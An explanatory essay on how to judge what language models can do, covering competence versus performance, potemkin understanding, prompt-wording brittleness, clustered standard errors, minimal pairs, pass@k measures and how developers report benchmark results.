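A complete proof or a working program is enough to show that a model has solved a problem, because the solution can be checked. A correct multiple-choice answer isn't enough, because the model may have guessed or reasoned badly, as when Sonar recommended driving to the car wash because it claimed that walking pollutes more. Failures on other tasks don't change whether the model solved this one. If the solution was in the training data, the model deserves less credit, but the solution is still correct.

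Showing that a model would solve most problems of some kind requires testing it on a sample of them. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of behaviour over groups of similar test questions. It treats a single failed question as an observation rather than a diagnosis, because unstable output, ambiguous wording or a fault in the marking program can also cause a failure. Companies announce the famous problems their models solve, but a single success is likewise little evidence of how many others the model would solve.

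The tester also has to define the kind of problem the claim covers. A failure on an easy problem counts against the claim if the problem is of that kind. For example, whether Bhatia's model "can solve the 15 puzzle" depends on whether the claim includes boards that are almost finished.

There is no agreed test for understanding. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes ability-based accounts, under which a machine understands something if it behaves well enough and succeeds on benchmarks. Understanding in this sense is much like being able to solve most problems in a very broad class, so failures on easy questions are direct evidence against it. People who contrast a model's statistical workings with "genuine" understanding may not accept any score as proof.

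Researchers disagree about "reasoning" in the same way. Participants at a workshop described by Stanford HAI had almost no consensus on how to define AI reasoning, or on whether it is a core property of these systems. They also discussed the "jingle fallacy", which means treating two different things as the same because they share a name. Someone who argues from a model's failure on an easy task can commit this fallacy by using a word such as "reasoning" for both people and models, and assuming that skills that go together in people also go together in a model.

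### Competence and performance

A student who knows the material can fail an exam because of nerves, and one who doesn't can pass by cheating. Cognitive scientists therefore distinguish competence, the underlying knowledge or capacity, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected it.

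Babies apparently expect unsupported objects to fall. In psychologists' puppet shows, they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. But they have poor control of their hands, so they drop even their favourite toys, as if they didn't know that things fall.

Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees might fail to learn English only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never learned its grammar. Firestone thinks this makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

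Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, observe that researchers usually apply the distinction to language models in only one direction. They doubt that a success shows competence, but readily assume that a failure shows incompetence. The two philosophers describe three kinds of obstacle that can make a competent model fail:

- **The test demands an extra skill.** In an experiment by Hu and Frank, asking a model which of two sentences was better often gave worse results than comparing the probabilities it assigned to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". A model can follow a grammatical rule without being able to answer questions about it.
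- **The model has too little computation.** One experimental model had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few internal steps it favoured "jars", and after more steps it favoured "glow sticks", which is correct.
- **Another process interferes.** Some small networks learned a general method for sums that wrap around like the hours on a clock. Answers they had memorised earlier still spoiled their results on new sums, until further training removed them.

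An unfair comparison can also make a model look less capable than it is. In one study, people did better than models on sentences with several clauses nested inside one another, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher, Lampinen, put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

A model's defenders can blame any failure on some obstacle, as happened with letter puzzles. In one, ABC changes to ABE and the solver has to change MNO in the same way, to MNQ. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person on several kinds of analogy, including these puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell then reordered the alphabet and took the resulting fall in the models' scores as evidence that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version requires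 counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly unless they can run code. People have to keep track of positions too, but they can look back at the alphabet.

Blaming a failure on an obstacle is convincing only if the model succeeds once someone removes it. Phi-2 performed much better when a computer did its arithmetic. But in Dai and Fan's counting experiment, turning reasoning on usually made no difference, so too little reasoning is a poor explanation for most of those failures.

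Millière and Rathkopf also warn against dismissing a success because the model's method isn't human. A network that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if no person would use that method. A network that only looks up stored sums fails on any sum it hasn't stored, so it can't add.

### What a model does when it tries

Philosophers have long explained abilities in terms of what someone would do under certain conditions. In the simplest version, being able to swim means that a person would swim if they tried, so a swimmer who stays on the beach still has the ability. Some philosophers have adapted this idea to language models. On their account, a model has an ability if there are some conditions, such as a suitable prompt, under which it reliably succeeds whenever it tries.

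A model is "trying" to do a task, in the sense used here, if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. This doesn't require a will or an intention. One way to test for it is to edit the question. The answer should change when the edit matters to the task and stay the same otherwise. Suppose a prompt tells a model to answer 12 whatever the question is, and then asks for 5 + 7. The answer is right, but it would also be 12 for 5 + 8, so the model isn't adding. The selectivity score from the car wash tests is a similar check.

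On this account, Claude Opus 4.6's refusals of scrambled competition problems don't count against its ability, because they weren't attempts. When o1 was given a trivial version of a famous puzzle and answered with the solution to the original, it arguably wasn't attempting the trivial version.

The account can also lead testers to overestimate a model. If they set aside every output that doesn't look like an attempt, they may credit the model with an ability it shows on only a handful of questions. Brittleness makes this worse, because a model whose answer changes with irrelevant wording doesn't meet the account's test for trying, so its mistakes may not count, even though the user still gets a wrong answer. The account is therefore better for establishing whether an ability exists under the best conditions than for predicting how often a user will benefit from it. Testers who use it should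 report how many outputs they set aside.

### Why a few questions are enough to test a person

A model's success on a test can mislead as well as its failure. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that a test that measures an ability well in people can mislead when a machine takes it. Tests for people rest on assumptions about the test taker that don't hold for AI systems, which can memorise text, retrieve near matches to a question and exploit shortcuts.

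Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) presents Mitchell's proposal to adapt methods from research on babies and animals, and mentions a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do mathematics. Clever Hans tapped out answers with its hoof, but it was reacting to small unconscious movements by people who knew the answer. Only a test in which the questioner didn't know the answer could reveal this.

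*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the worry about human tests. An exam covers a tiny fraction of possible questions about a concept, but it works because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two examples reveal the mistake.

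A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year must be divisible by 400. The table shows which years four invented test takers would call leap years, with their mistakes in bold.

| Test taker | 1900 | 2000 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the rule | no | yes | yes |
| Person who thinks every fourth year counts | **yes** | yes | yes |
| Person who thinks century years never count | no | **no** | yes |
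| Model with an unusual misunderstanding | no | yes | **no** |

If people had only these two misunderstandings, asking about 1900 and 2000 would be enough to test any person, but the model would pass the same test and still be wrong about an ordinary year such as 2028.

Mancoridis and colleagues call an interpretation of a concept f. It is a function that labels every possible example as valid or invalid, and f\* is the correct one. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S such that, for every interpretation f that a person might have,

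if f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S, then f = f\*

In the example, 1900 and 2000 form a keystone. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the façades of Potemkin villages, if it answers every keystone question correctly but its interpretation of the concept is wrong elsewhere. Tests designed for people are therefore valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people.

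Benchmark scores keep some value even if that condition fails. A model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another sample from the same source. But the score no longer supports conclusions about how well the model uses the concept elsewhere, which is usually what people care about.

Taken literally, the definition requires f to match f\* on every possible example. A person who knows the leap year rule but makes one careless mistake wouldn't meet this standard either. The framework also assumes that each test taker has one fixed answer to every question, although a model's answer can change from run to run.

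### Defining a concept and then using it

Mancoridis and colleagues looked for potemkins using definitions as the keystone. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. Of the 224 definitions, 211 (94.2%) were correct. The researchers then tested whether each model could use the concepts it had defined correctly by asking it to judge whether an example fitted the concept, write an example that met certain conditions, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit.

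In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then wrote lines that didn't rhyme. When the researchers asked, it recognised that its lines didn't rhyme.

The table shows the percentage of wrong answers for concepts the model had defined correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rates for judging examples so that guessing would give an error rate of 100% instead of 50%. The table gives the rates before doubling.

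| Model | Judging examples | Writing examples | Editing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5 | 23 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 26.5 | 38 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.5 | 38 | 36 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 23.5 | 39 | 52 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33 | 62 | 52 |
| All seven models | 27.5 | 40 | 40 |

Each model wrote only about 30 examples, so its error rate in that column has a standard error of 8 or 9 percentage points. But the overall gap between how well the models define concepts and how well they use them is far too large to come from chance. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 did no better overall than DeepSeek V3, the model it was built on.

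A model might have a wrong but consistent idea of a concept, or apply the concept inconsistently. To find out which, the researchers asked models to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate prompt whether what they had written was an example of it. The models contradicted themselves in 11% of cases on average. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o and 1.5% for the reasoning model o3-mini.

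Another test needs no human grading. When a model answered a question from MMLU correctly, it had to write five related questions, answer them and grade its own answers. The researchers also asked for slightly wrong answers, in case the model approved everything. The grade differed from the expected one 31% of the time. They call this a lower bound on misunderstanding. Either the answer or the grade must be wrong when the two disagree, but a wrong answer that the model approves goes uncounted.

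In one example, Claude correctly said that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question in which one person's father's grandfather was the brother of another person's mother's grandfather, and correctly answered that the two people were third cousins. When Claude graded this answer, it disagreed with it. Someone who understands cousins could also lose track of a generation here, so a disagreement can come from a slip as well as from a misunderstanding. Ambiguous questions could also cause disagreements. o3-mini rarely contradicted itself about its own examples but got an unexpected grade 33% of the time in this test, so the two procedures don't seem to measure the same weakness.

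### Criticism of the potemkin experiment

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the assumption about people. It argues that students often memorise definitions to pass exams but can't apply them, and that some people can give examples of a concept they can't define. If so, defining a concept isn't a reliable test of understanding for people either. It also criticises the study's lack of human results for comparison and its source of examples for psychological biases, 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Behavioural scientists labelled these Reddit posts, but whether one shows a particular bias can be a matter of opinion.

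The post's author also accuses the researchers of inflating their figures by doubling them, and so halves them all. Halving is right for the figures on judging examples and for the two later tests. But according to the paper, the figures for writing and editing weren't doubled, so the 40% error rates stand. The author still accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise badly, and guesses that people would make fewer mistakes.

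Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated the objection that giving one correct definition is too easy a test of understanding. They simulated a stricter test, in which a model also had to judge several examples correctly, and then checked whether it got ten more right. Models that passed longer tests were only modestly more likely to get all ten right. But that standard is demanding, since a person who is right 95% of the time would get all ten only about 60% of the time. They also say that people who understand the concepts wouldn't make the mistakes they present, but they support this with examples and didn't test people.

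The experiment shows that, for these models from early 2025 or before, correctly defining a concept was weak evidence of being able to apply it. It doesn't show how much the models differ from people, because that would require human results on the same tasks.

*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reverses the task by giving six models definitions to judge. The models had trouble recognising correct definitions but were much better at finding mistakes in faulty ones. The study attributes this to superficial knowledge of how terms are connected, and describes a bias toward rejecting definitions. That bias alone could produce part of this result, because a model that rejected every definition would catch all the faulty ones.

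### What people infer from one answer

A single good answer can mislead researchers too. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), which examines using language models in place of human participants, warns that when a model's answers resemble people's, researchers may expect the same resemblance on related tasks. For example, they may expect a model that can define a metaphor to recognise one.

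*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected 18,972 judgements to measure how ordinary people generalise. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then change the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including all the subjects in MMLU. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would lead people to change their estimates.

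BERT predicts that people revise their expectations about another question 46% of the time after seeing a wrong answer and 32% of the time after seeing a right one. In one pair of questions, a right answer to a basic question about colour hardly changes what people expect on a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer is more likely to change it. People seem to assume that someone who fails an easy task will fail a harder one.

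Vafa and colleagues use a thought experiment to show how such inferences can make a better model less useful. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is normally easier. Suppose users correctly use the weaker model only for arithmetic but trust the stronger one with all three subjects. If they ask 100 questions per subject, the weaker model gets all 100 right, while the stronger one gets 100 of 300 wrong.

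Similar mismatches occurred with a real model, Llama 2 70B. After seeing it answer an economics question correctly, people became more confident that it could add, subtract and multiply a series of small numbers, but it got the arithmetic wrong. It also kept track of players swapping positions in one football question but failed on another with almost the same wording.

The researchers then scored how well people's expectations would match the results of eight models. If b is a person's belief that the model will answer correctly, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score for one question is

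yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

A larger α puts more weight on the model's wrong answers. It corresponds to a more cautious user, who relies on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). This threshold is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99. The researchers averaged the scores and divided the result by the highest possible average. At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. At 99%, it had the worst, 0.379, while the much weaker Alpaca 7B had the best, 0.392.

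They conclude that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. The evidence for a difference between models is weak, though, because the gap is only 0.013 and comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions. The score is also divided by the highest possible average, so GPT-4 gets no credit for making fewer mistakes. With α = 99, nearly all the weight falls on wrong answers, so the score is roughly how much people doubted the model on the questions it got wrong. A score of 0.38 means people still thought the model had about a 62% chance of answering those questions correctly, and the figure is similar for all eight models. The study is therefore better evidence that people can't predict which questions a model will get wrong than that stronger models are harder to predict. These beliefs are also BERT's estimates, and people may have learned more about models'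 weaknesses since 2024.

### Dangerous abilities and dependable ones

An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can help design a toxic molecule needs different evidence from a clinic that wants it to summarise doctors' notes. A few successes may be enough to cause harm when an ability is dangerous, so failure on one wording is weak evidence that the model lacks it. Suppose a model succeeds at a harmful task in 2% of attempts. An evaluator who tries once will probably see it fail, but someone who makes 200 independent attempts has a 98% chance of at least one success.

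Repeated failures on one wording don't show that a model lacks an ability. If the Alice puzzle had been a dangerous task, an evaluator who used only the version with four sisters would have missed GPT-4's ability to solve it, however many times they ran the test. Refusals are even weaker evidence, because a model that refuses a request in one form may comply with it in another. To conclude that a model lacks an ability, an evaluator needs to see it fail across many wordings, prompts and amounts of computing time, with whatever tools an attacker would have, and even then someone may later find a prompt that works.

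A single success is weak evidence that a model is reliable enough to deploy. A model that is right 70% of the time will probably pass a one-question trial, and it has about a one in three chance of passing three in a row. The clinic needs to run many trials on notes like its own, in the varied ways its staff write them, and find out which mistakes recur. It should test dose copying separately, because a model can answer difficult medical questions and still copy a dose incorrectly. A model that makes this mistake may still be able to design a toxic molecule, so the evaluator can't treat the clinic's failed trial as evidence that the model is safe.

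## How to measure ability when wording changes the score

The clinic will probably look at published benchmark scores before running its own trials. A score on medical exam questions is useful only if the exam measures something that also matters for summarising notes. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) discusses this as construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability the test is meant to measure.

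Testers can't measure an ability such as mathematical reasoning directly, so they rely on indirect signs. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two. Scores on different tests of the same ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Brittleness weakens both, because a score that depends on wording partly measures how well the model copes with that wording. The steps below reduce the problem, but each has a drawback.

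### Test several wordings and report the spread

Many benchmarks use one instruction for all the questions in a task. If a model does poorly with that instruction, adding more questions won't correct its score. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, argued for testing many instructions. They collected about 5,000 paraphrased instructions and tested 20 models on 39 tasks, with 6.5 million test instances.

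One instruction was to create a word that didn't include a given letter. Changing the full stop at the end to a colon raised Nous-Hermes's accuracy from 4% to 65%. In similar instructions, changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's score by 28 points on average but raised Flan-T5-XL's by 46. These models are small and old, and Romanou and colleagues later found that paraphrasing did little harm to most newer ones.

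Mizrahi and colleagues propose different summary measures for different users. A developer who builds a product around one fixed instruction can choose the best one, so the model's best score matters. A company presenting a new model should report the average over all instructions. For a chatbot that has to handle many tasks in users' own words, they combine the two:

combined score = best × (1 − (best − average))

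The table shows two invented models, with all figures in percent.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Best | Average | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 90 | 70 | 50 | 90 | 70 | 72 |
| Model D | 76 | 74 | 72 | 76 | 74 | 74.5 |

Model C is the better choice for the product with a fixed instruction, and Model D for the chatbot. In the study, models based on LLaMA similarly matched those based on T5 on their best instructions for the simple language tasks but had lower averages.

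Chance can inflate a model's best score across many wordings. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, whatever the instruction, and a tester tries 240 instructions on 100 random questions each. The highest-scoring instruction will score about 64%. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore advise developers to confirm the chosen instruction on new questions. Chance can also push the lowest score down, so testers should always say how many wordings they tried.

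Cost is the main obstacle to testing many wordings. Mizrahi and colleagues left OpenAI's models out of their main experiment partly because running it all on GPT-4 would have cost thousands of dollars. Testing has since become easier to set up. Romanou and colleagues built their tool on a widely used open-source testing program, so it can alter the prompts of any text benchmark the program supports. Their tests of open-weight models took an estimated 300 hours on a single graphics processor. They also warn that paraphrases written by a language model may be easier for models than what people type, because the paraphrases use more uniform language. A tester should therefore include some wordings from real users.

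### Count related questions as related

Variants of one question give less information than the same number of separate questions. A model that has solved 49 versions of a problem about toys will probably solve the fiftieth, so that result adds little. The usual formula for the standard error ignores this and makes the score look too precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which social scientists use for data that come in groups.

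Apple's researchers built a test from school arithmetic with 100 templates and 50 variants of each. In a test like this, m is the number of variants per template, and ρ is the correlation between a model's results on two variants of the same template. If ρ is 0, the result on one variant doesn't help predict the result on another, while if ρ is 1, the model gets either all the variants of a template right or all of them wrong.

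A single right-or-wrong answer has variance v = p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. The variance of the number of correct answers within one template is the sum of m such variances, plus a covariance of ρv for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different variants:

mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the answers were independent, the variance would be only mv. The term in brackets, called the design effect, is the ratio of the true variance to mv. With 50 variants and a correlation of 0.5, it is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5. The 5,000 answers therefore contain as much information as 5,000 / 25.5, or about 196, independent questions. At 90% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.09 / 196), or 2.1 percentage points. The usual formula would give √(0.09 / 5,000), or 0.4 points.

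The next table keeps the correlation at 0.5 and the accuracy at 90%, and changes the design of the test.

| Templates | Variants of each | Answers | Design effect | Worth this many independent questions | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 3 | 167 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 25.5 | 196 | 2.1 |
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 5.5 | 909 | 1.0 |
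| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.4 |

With 100 templates, no number of variants can make the average more precise than 200 independent questions would. A tester who can collect 5,000 answers and wants a precise average would do better to write more templates. Writing templates takes more human time than generating variants, and the tester still needs a few variants of each template to see whether wording matters.

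The correlation has to be estimated from the data. In Miller's real examples, accounting for clustering made the standard error 1.1 to 3 times as large. The largest increase was on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and it implies a correlation of roughly 0.5. On a set of school problems translated into ten languages, the standard error became 1.9 times as large, which implies a correlation of about 0.3.

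The correlation may have been lower in the Apple test itself. Each of its 50 tests contained one variant of every template, so differences between templates couldn't add to the spread of scores. In ICLR Blogposts, Ivanova and colleagues suggested that this kind of correlation explains why the scores varied slightly less than their formula predicted. For Phi-3.5-mini, the shortfall implies a correlation of about 0.2, though with a wide margin of error. At that correlation, the 5,000 variants would give about as much information as 460 independent questions.

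Clustering matters only when people use a benchmark to predict performance on questions beyond its templates, but they nearly always do. Someone who wants to know only how a model does on these 100 templates can leave out the uncertainty from choosing them, which lowers the standard error in the example to 0.3 points.

### Check that the variants are equivalent

Faulty variants distort scores most when a model must answer every version of a question correctly to get credit. If each question has four variants and 10% of all variants are faulty, about a third of the questions contain at least one faulty variant, and a perfect model would seem to fail them.

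A program can do part of the work of checking that a reworded mathematical statement keeps its meaning. Thomas and Thomas used computer algebra to check restatements that rearrange a formula, but experts had to check those that replace a term with its definition. Lean had verified only the original theorems. Checking the paraphrases by logic too would require translating each one into a formal language, and the translation can be wrong. Even provably equivalent statements may differ in difficulty.

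Human raters can judge ordinary prose. Mizrahi and colleagues had an annotator read every machine-written instruction, and the annotator rejected 10% of them for one benchmark and 16% for another. They still concluded that manual checking was unnecessary. That may be reasonable for an average over 200 instructions, where a few bad ones change little, but it would be a mistake for a score that requires a correct answer to every version. Raters also disagree. When two people checked 30 of the restated theorems, their agreement was only 0.47 out of a possible 1. Having several raters answer each version without the answer key is safer, but it is also the most expensive check.

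Agreement among models is the cheapest way to check a restatement for errors. Thomas and Thomas flag a restatement if at least six of nine models accept the original theorem but fail the restatement, and they put the cost at under $10. In a small trial, the check caught all eight errors that had made a true statement false and raised no false alarms. It missed an error that didn't affect whether the expected answer was right.

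The method can also remove good questions, because it can't distinguish a fair variant that most models get wrong from a faulty one. Thomas and Thomas used four models to check 129 groups of questions in MathCheck, a published benchmark. The check flagged four paraphrases, and removing them moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth. They say only GPT-4o had given the expected answers to these paraphrases. But a rule that deletes questions most models get wrong will always disadvantage a model that alone gets them right. A person should therefore read every flagged question before anyone removes it.

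### Score minimal pairs together

A model that always says "true" would get every restated theorem right, just as one that always says "drive" would get every car wash question right. To control for this, Thomas and Thomas wrote a false counterpart for each of 50 theorems, for example by dropping a condition, and paraphrased both versions. Always saying "true" would then score 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 89.3%, so neither relied on always saying "true".

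Rewording more often made these models reject a true theorem than accept a false one. Haiku accepted all versions of a true theorem only 50% of the time but rejected all versions of a false one 82% of the time. For Sonnet, the figures were 74% and 86%.

A stricter method gives credit only when a model gets both halves of a pair right. Suppose two models each answer 80% of the questions in 100 pairs correctly. The first gets both halves right in 80 pairs and both wrong in 20, so its pair score is 80%. The second gets both right in 60 pairs, but in the other 40 it gives the same answer to both halves despite the edit and gets only one right, so its pair score is 60%. A model that always gives the same answer scores zero, and one that answers by coin flip averages 25%.

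Testing with pairs of questions doubles the number of questions for each situation, and people have to check both. Careless slips also count more, because a model must answer both questions correctly to pass a pair. A model with an independent 5% error rate on each question fails almost 10% of its pairs. Testers should therefore publish the ordinary accuracy as well.

### Repeat the runs and choose the measure to fit the decision

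Repeated runs make an average score more precise, but only up to a point. Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. Running each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the score by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. More runs can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. After a few runs, it is better to add new questions than to keep repeating the same ones.

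Setting the temperature to zero takes less computation than repeated runs, but in a similar example it triples the part of the variance that extra runs can't remove. For one-word answers, Miller suggests scoring the probability the model gives the right answer, which needs no repeats. Hua and colleagues found that a shortcut of this kind made scores depend heavily on the instructions, so these scores are worth checking against answers the model writes.

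Whether to report pass@k or pass^k alongside the average (pass@1) depends on what happens to wrong answers.

| Decision | Measure over runs | Measure over wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a proof that a program can check | pass@k, with k set by the budget | Best wording |
| Build a product with one fixed instruction | pass@1, or pass^k if mistakes are costly | Best wording, confirmed on new questions |
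| Let staff use answers without checking them | pass^k | Average and worst, or success on every wording |
| Rule out a dangerous ability | pass@k, with a large k | Best wording anyone can find |

Testers should choose a value of k that reflects actual use and run every question at least k times. If they publish the number of correct runs for each question and wording, readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

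### Include questions that nobody chose because models fail them

Questions chosen because models fail them, such as those in Humanity's First Exam, can't show how often models fail in everyday use. The evidence for testing many wordings has a similar weakness, because Mizrahi and colleagues chose the ten simple language tasks on which models had scored lowest in an earlier study. On these tasks, different instructions produced very different rankings of the models, with agreement between 0.27 and 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was higher, between 0.63 and 0.87, on 15 reasoning tasks from another benchmark. Choosing the lowest-scoring tasks may explain part of the difference.

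To estimate an everyday error rate, a tester has to define the range of tasks and draw questions from it at random, without discarding those that every model solves. Bean and colleagues use the AIME to show what goes wrong otherwise. Competitors can't use calculators, so the organisers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can solve problems with larger numbers.

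Random testing takes many questions when a model rarely fails. At an error rate of 1%, a tester needs about 3,000 independent questions to see 30 mistakes. If a model makes no mistakes on 300 questions, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%, yet the usual formula gives a standard error of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that the usual methods don't represent uncertainty adequately on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. The warning also applies to a test with 5,000 variants of 100 templates, because variants of the same template aren't independent and the effective sample is much smaller than 5,000.

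A practical compromise is to keep two sets of questions, one drawn at random and one chosen for difficulty, and never combine their scores.

### What testers and developers report now

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Random sampling was used at least in part by 17.1%. Another 12.3% took all their questions from readily available datasets, and a further 27.0% did so in part. Agreement between two reviewers of the same paper was only moderate (0.52), so these percentages are approximate. The review's coverage also ends before most of the rewording studies appeared.

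The model reports of 2026 give more detail about repeated runs. Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* gives pass@1 at default sampling settings, averaged over several trials for smaller benchmarks. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's June report on Claude Fable 5 generally averages five trials at the highest reasoning effort. Neither average shows how many questions a model gets right on every trial, and five trials of one prompt can't show how the model would score if the prompt were reworded.

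Comparisons between companies are even less reliable, because the models may have been tested with different prompts, reasoning settings and numbers of trials. Google takes most of its rivals' scores from the rivals' own reports, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 generally uses other developers' published results or public leaderboards.

Some reports include error bars, but readers can't always tell what they show. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* quotes an Anthropic label, "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". The label doesn't make clear whether the bars show a standard error or a confidence interval. If the method resamples only the runs within each problem, the bars also leave out the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

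Independent testers can at least treat all models alike. Artificial Analysis uses standardised prompts, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists how many times it runs each of the nine tests in its main index. Four tests run once, three run three times and two run five times. Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the tests run three times, has only 66 tasks. If the tasks' difficulty were spread evenly, as in Miller's example, a model's score would have a standard error of about 4.6 points. Standardised prompts prevent companies from choosing their own, but they may still suit some models better than others.

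The statistics are no longer much of an obstacle. *evalci* (2026) presents free software that uses decades-old methods to handle repeated runs and comparisons on the same questions. The software takes a table of results for each question, so testers have to keep those results and not only the final score.

### When a ranking is enough

Rankings often survive rewording, as Lunardi and colleagues found on six benchmarks, so much of this work may seem unnecessary. Romanou and colleagues found that when prompts included worked examples, extra spaces and split words left the order of six open models almost unchanged, with rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.96. But the mildest changes still altered the order somewhere in about half the tasks, usually by swapping models that were close together.

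A ranking from one wording is therefore good enough for drawing up a shortlist when the models are far apart, or for checking whether this year's models are better than those of three years ago. It isn't enough to choose between two close models. For that, the tester should give both models the same questions and calculate the standard error of the difference:

SE(difference) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

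Here r is the correlation between the two models' scores on the same questions. In the test with 100 templates, each model had a standard error of 2.1 points. With r = 0.5, the difference also has a standard error of 2.1 points, compared with 3.0 if the models had answered different questions. So a gap of less than about four points could be due to the choice of templates.

The choice of rewordings can also affect how models rank. In the study by Thomas and Thomas, GPT-4o tied for first of nine models on theorems with a reversed comparison and came seventh on theorems with an expanded definition. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came seventh on the first group and third on the second. Both groups were small, so the exact places mean little, but a buyer should still give most weight to the kinds of rewording that its users will produce.

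A ranking can't show whether any model is good enough. If every model loses ten points when the clinic's staff write requests in their own words, the ranking stays the same, but the best model may make too many mistakes for the clinic to use it. An evaluator who has to rule out a dangerous ability can't rely on a ranking either, because a model in last place may still have it.
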